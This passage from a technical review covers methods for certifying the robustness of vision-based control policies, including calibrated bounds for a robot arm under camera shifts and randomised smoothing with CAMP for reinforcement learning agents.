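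In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied another braking task, with two state variables, 32 × 32 images and a policy trained with DDPG. They divided the initial set into 10,000 cells. For greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe trajectory in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 GPU-hours.

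For colour images, they built a camera model with extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, and settled just over 80 per cent of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. To do so, they had to replace the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention, with a simpler one. In ten GPU-hours, their method verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the attention network estimates distances more than twice as accurately.

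Both groups state that their proofs apply only to the loop with the artificial camera. They measure how closely its images match the originals, but no theorem bounds the difference.

### A small set behind the encoder

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, from August 2026, places the set after the encoder instead. Its visuomotor policy turns images into movements of a simulated robot arm. One fixed camera and one on the arm's wrist each feed a ResNet18 encoder, a standard image-recognition network whose weights stay frozen during training. A linear layer compresses the encoders' 1,024 outputs to 32 numbers, called the bottleneck. A small network then combines these with the arm's own sensor readings and a code for the task, and returns ten steps of seven commands each.

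The fixed camera may rotate by up to 1 degree about each of three axes and move by up to 1 millimetre along each. The researchers measured how much these movements change the bottleneck values in recorded states. In 95 per cent of the states, no value changed by more than about 0.240 standardised units. They enclose the 32 values in a box with this half-width, which is a zonotope with 32 generators, and propagate it through the small network. Training penalises the width of the resulting action set, much as Wendl and colleagues do.

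Without the compression, when the researchers applied the same training to all 1,024 encoder outputs, the best policy completed only about half of its runs, and stricter width targets reduced success to zero.

This policy learns by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. The method should carry over to reinforcement learning, with a reinforcement learning objective replacing the imitation loss, because neither the enclosure nor the calibration depends on how the network was trained. The experiments do not test this.

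### The certain part and the probable part

The step from the bottleneck to the action is certain because, for every point in the box, the output zonotope contains the action that the small network returns.

Whether a new camera view falls inside the box is a matter of probability, because the method has no sound enclosure of the encoder's response to all camera poses. Let γ be the probability that the bottleneck leaves the box in at least one state of a run. Then

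P(action change > u) ≤ γ + P(zonotope bound > u).

The 95 per cent figure applies to one state, while the experiments examine 16 states in each run, so it does not mean that γ is 5 per cent. The states in a run are not independent, because they share a single camera pose. If they were, all 16 would stay inside the box in only 44 per cent of runs. The measured shares were 100, 92 and 76 per cent for the three random seeds.

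### Calibrating the change in action

The researchers' main bound avoids this problem by calibrating the change in action directly. They draw one random camera pose for each of n runs and record the largest resulting change in any arm command, leaving out the gripper. They then sort these n scores from smallest to largest. For an accepted failure probability α, the bound q is the score in position

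k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is conformal prediction, which Ma and colleagues applied to model errors.

With n = 200 and α = 0.01, the formula gives 201 · 0.99 = 198.99, so k = 199 and q is the second-largest score. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds q with probability at most 2/201, just under 1 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee needs at least 99 calibration runs, because with fewer runs k would be larger than n.

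The probability is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run. An unlucky set of 200 calibration runs can produce a bound that fails more than 1 per cent of the time, and the bound may fail more often in some scenes than in others.

The formula also does not use the zonotope. It gives a valid q for any policy, and set-based training only helps make q smaller.

### Results on a robot arm

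In the main experiment, a robot arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer, a task from the LIBERO benchmark for robot manipulation. The researchers continued training the same policy in four ways, with three random seeds each. Consistency training makes the policy's actions similar for shifted and unshifted views. Adversarial training penalises the largest change that an attack finds inside the bottleneck box. The table gives the results for the three seeds, in the units of the arm's commands.

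| Further training | 99 per cent bound q | Half-width of the zonotope enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231, 0.181, 0.191 | 691, 321, 650 |
| Consistency | 0.220, 0.201, 0.186 | 693, 371, 653 |
| Adversarial | 0.173, 0.138, 0.114 | 506, 171, 483 |
| Set-based | 0.111, 0.113, 0.077 | 3.3, 1.7, 2.5 |

Set-based training roughly halved q compared with imitation alone. On 100 further runs, the bounds held in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. All policies except the first adversarial one completed at least 85 per cent of their test runs, with and without camera shifts.

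Only set-based training brought the enclosures down from the hundreds, but they are still too wide to be very useful. In robosuite, the simulator behind LIBERO, arm commands normally lie between −1 and 1, so a half-width of 1.7 can cover the whole range. A calibrated bound based on the zonotopes had a median of about 1.9 for the set-trained policies, compared with 0.111 for q.

A test on ten tasks, with one seed each, gave more mixed results. Set-based training reduced q by a median factor of 2.03 compared with ordinary training on varied images. However, the set-trained policies reached 85 per cent success on only three tasks, and the ordinary policies did so on one. Average success with the unshifted camera fell from 67 to 59 per cent. On the bowl task, the set-trained policy had a larger q than the ordinary policy in this test (0.293 against 0.250).

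### Adding noise to every image

Randomised smoothing, the alternative to CAROL's learned model mentioned earlier, uses no sets, only fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved what this achieves. Suppose that, without an attacker, the noisy policy reaches a given total reward with probability p. If an attacker's changes over the whole episode have a combined Euclidean length of at most B, the probability is still at least

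Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, this is Φ(1.64 − 1) = 0.74. For B = 2σ, it is only 0.36.

A similar theorem already existed for image classifiers, where a perturbation only shifts the noise distribution. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions can reveal earlier noise, and the attacker can adapt to it. Kumar and colleagues showed that this adaptation does not worsen the bound. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget on one coordinate of the first observation.

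The same worst case makes the bound weak for long games. In a version of Pong that ends after one point, the certified reward was higher than an undefended agent's reward under attack, but for a full game to 21 points, the certificate was useless. The formula allows for a perturbation that ruins every later round, although in Pong the rounds hardly affect each other.

### Training for a larger certified reward: CAMP

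*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains policies specifically for this certificate. CAMP, short for Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy, applies to DQN agents and penalises a small gap between the two highest action values under noise, because a larger gap makes the agent's choice harder to change. Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning inflated the action values, so a second network learns them without the penalty and the policy imitates that network's choices.

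To certify a policy, the researchers play 10,000 episodes with noise and apply Kumar's formula to each level of reward. For example, suppose an agent scores 200 in 90 per cent of episodes and 50 in the rest, an average of 185. With B = 0.5σ, the probability of scoring 200 is still at least Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = 0.78. The certified average is then 50 + 150 · 0.78 = 167, before a correction for the limited number of episodes.

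CAMP achieved up to twice the certified reward of policies trained with noise alone. The largest gain was on a version of cartpole in which the agent receives the last five observations. The gains were smaller on three Atari games with 84 × 84 images. CAMP also increased the training time for one-point Pong from 13 to 28 GPU-hours.

Smoothing works with large images because it only has to run the policy, but it certifies only tiny changes to them. In the Atari experiments, pixel values range from 0 to 255, and σ is at most 25.5. Turning one black pixel white in one frame takes a budget of B = 255, which is 10σ even at the largest σ. The guaranteed probability is then practically zero, however well the agent plays. A budget of 63.75, spread evenly over 100 frames, allows each pixel to change by less than a tenth of one grey level.

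The noise can also lower performance when there is no attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing cut the attack-free success rate to about 65 per cent. Its agents therefore run without the noise, so the certificate does not cover them.

Other work adapts the idea to large vision-language models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's free-form answers into discrete classes, such as robot commands, so that smoothing can certify the class. *CertVLA* (2026) addresses attacks on a limited part of the image and compares the robot's certified actions with those the model would predict if the attack were erased.

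### What each method assumes

| | Bottleneck set with calibration | Policy smoothing with CAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Covered change | random camera shift from a stated distribution | any pixel changes within a total budget |
| Guaranteed quantity | largest change in an arm command | average total reward |
| Where chance enters | the calibration runs, the new run and its camera pose | the sampled episodes and the added noise |
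| Main condition | new runs resemble the calibration runs | the agent adds the same noise in use |

Neither method covers an adversary who chooses the worst camera pose within the allowed range. Calibration assumes a random pose, and even a small rotation can change far more pixels than the smoothing budget allows.

Neither the calibrated bound nor smoothing proves that the robot avoids a collision. The calibrated bound compares actions in states recorded with an unshifted camera, so it does not cover the new states the arm would reach if a camera shift changed its commands. Smoothing accounts for whole episodes but bounds only their average reward.

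The visuomotor study suggests replacing the calibrated box with a proved enclosure of the bottleneck values for all allowed camera poses. This would remove the probability from the bound on single decisions, but it would require a sound model of how the image changes with the camera's pose. It would also require enclosing the deep encoder, which the bottleneck was meant to avoid.
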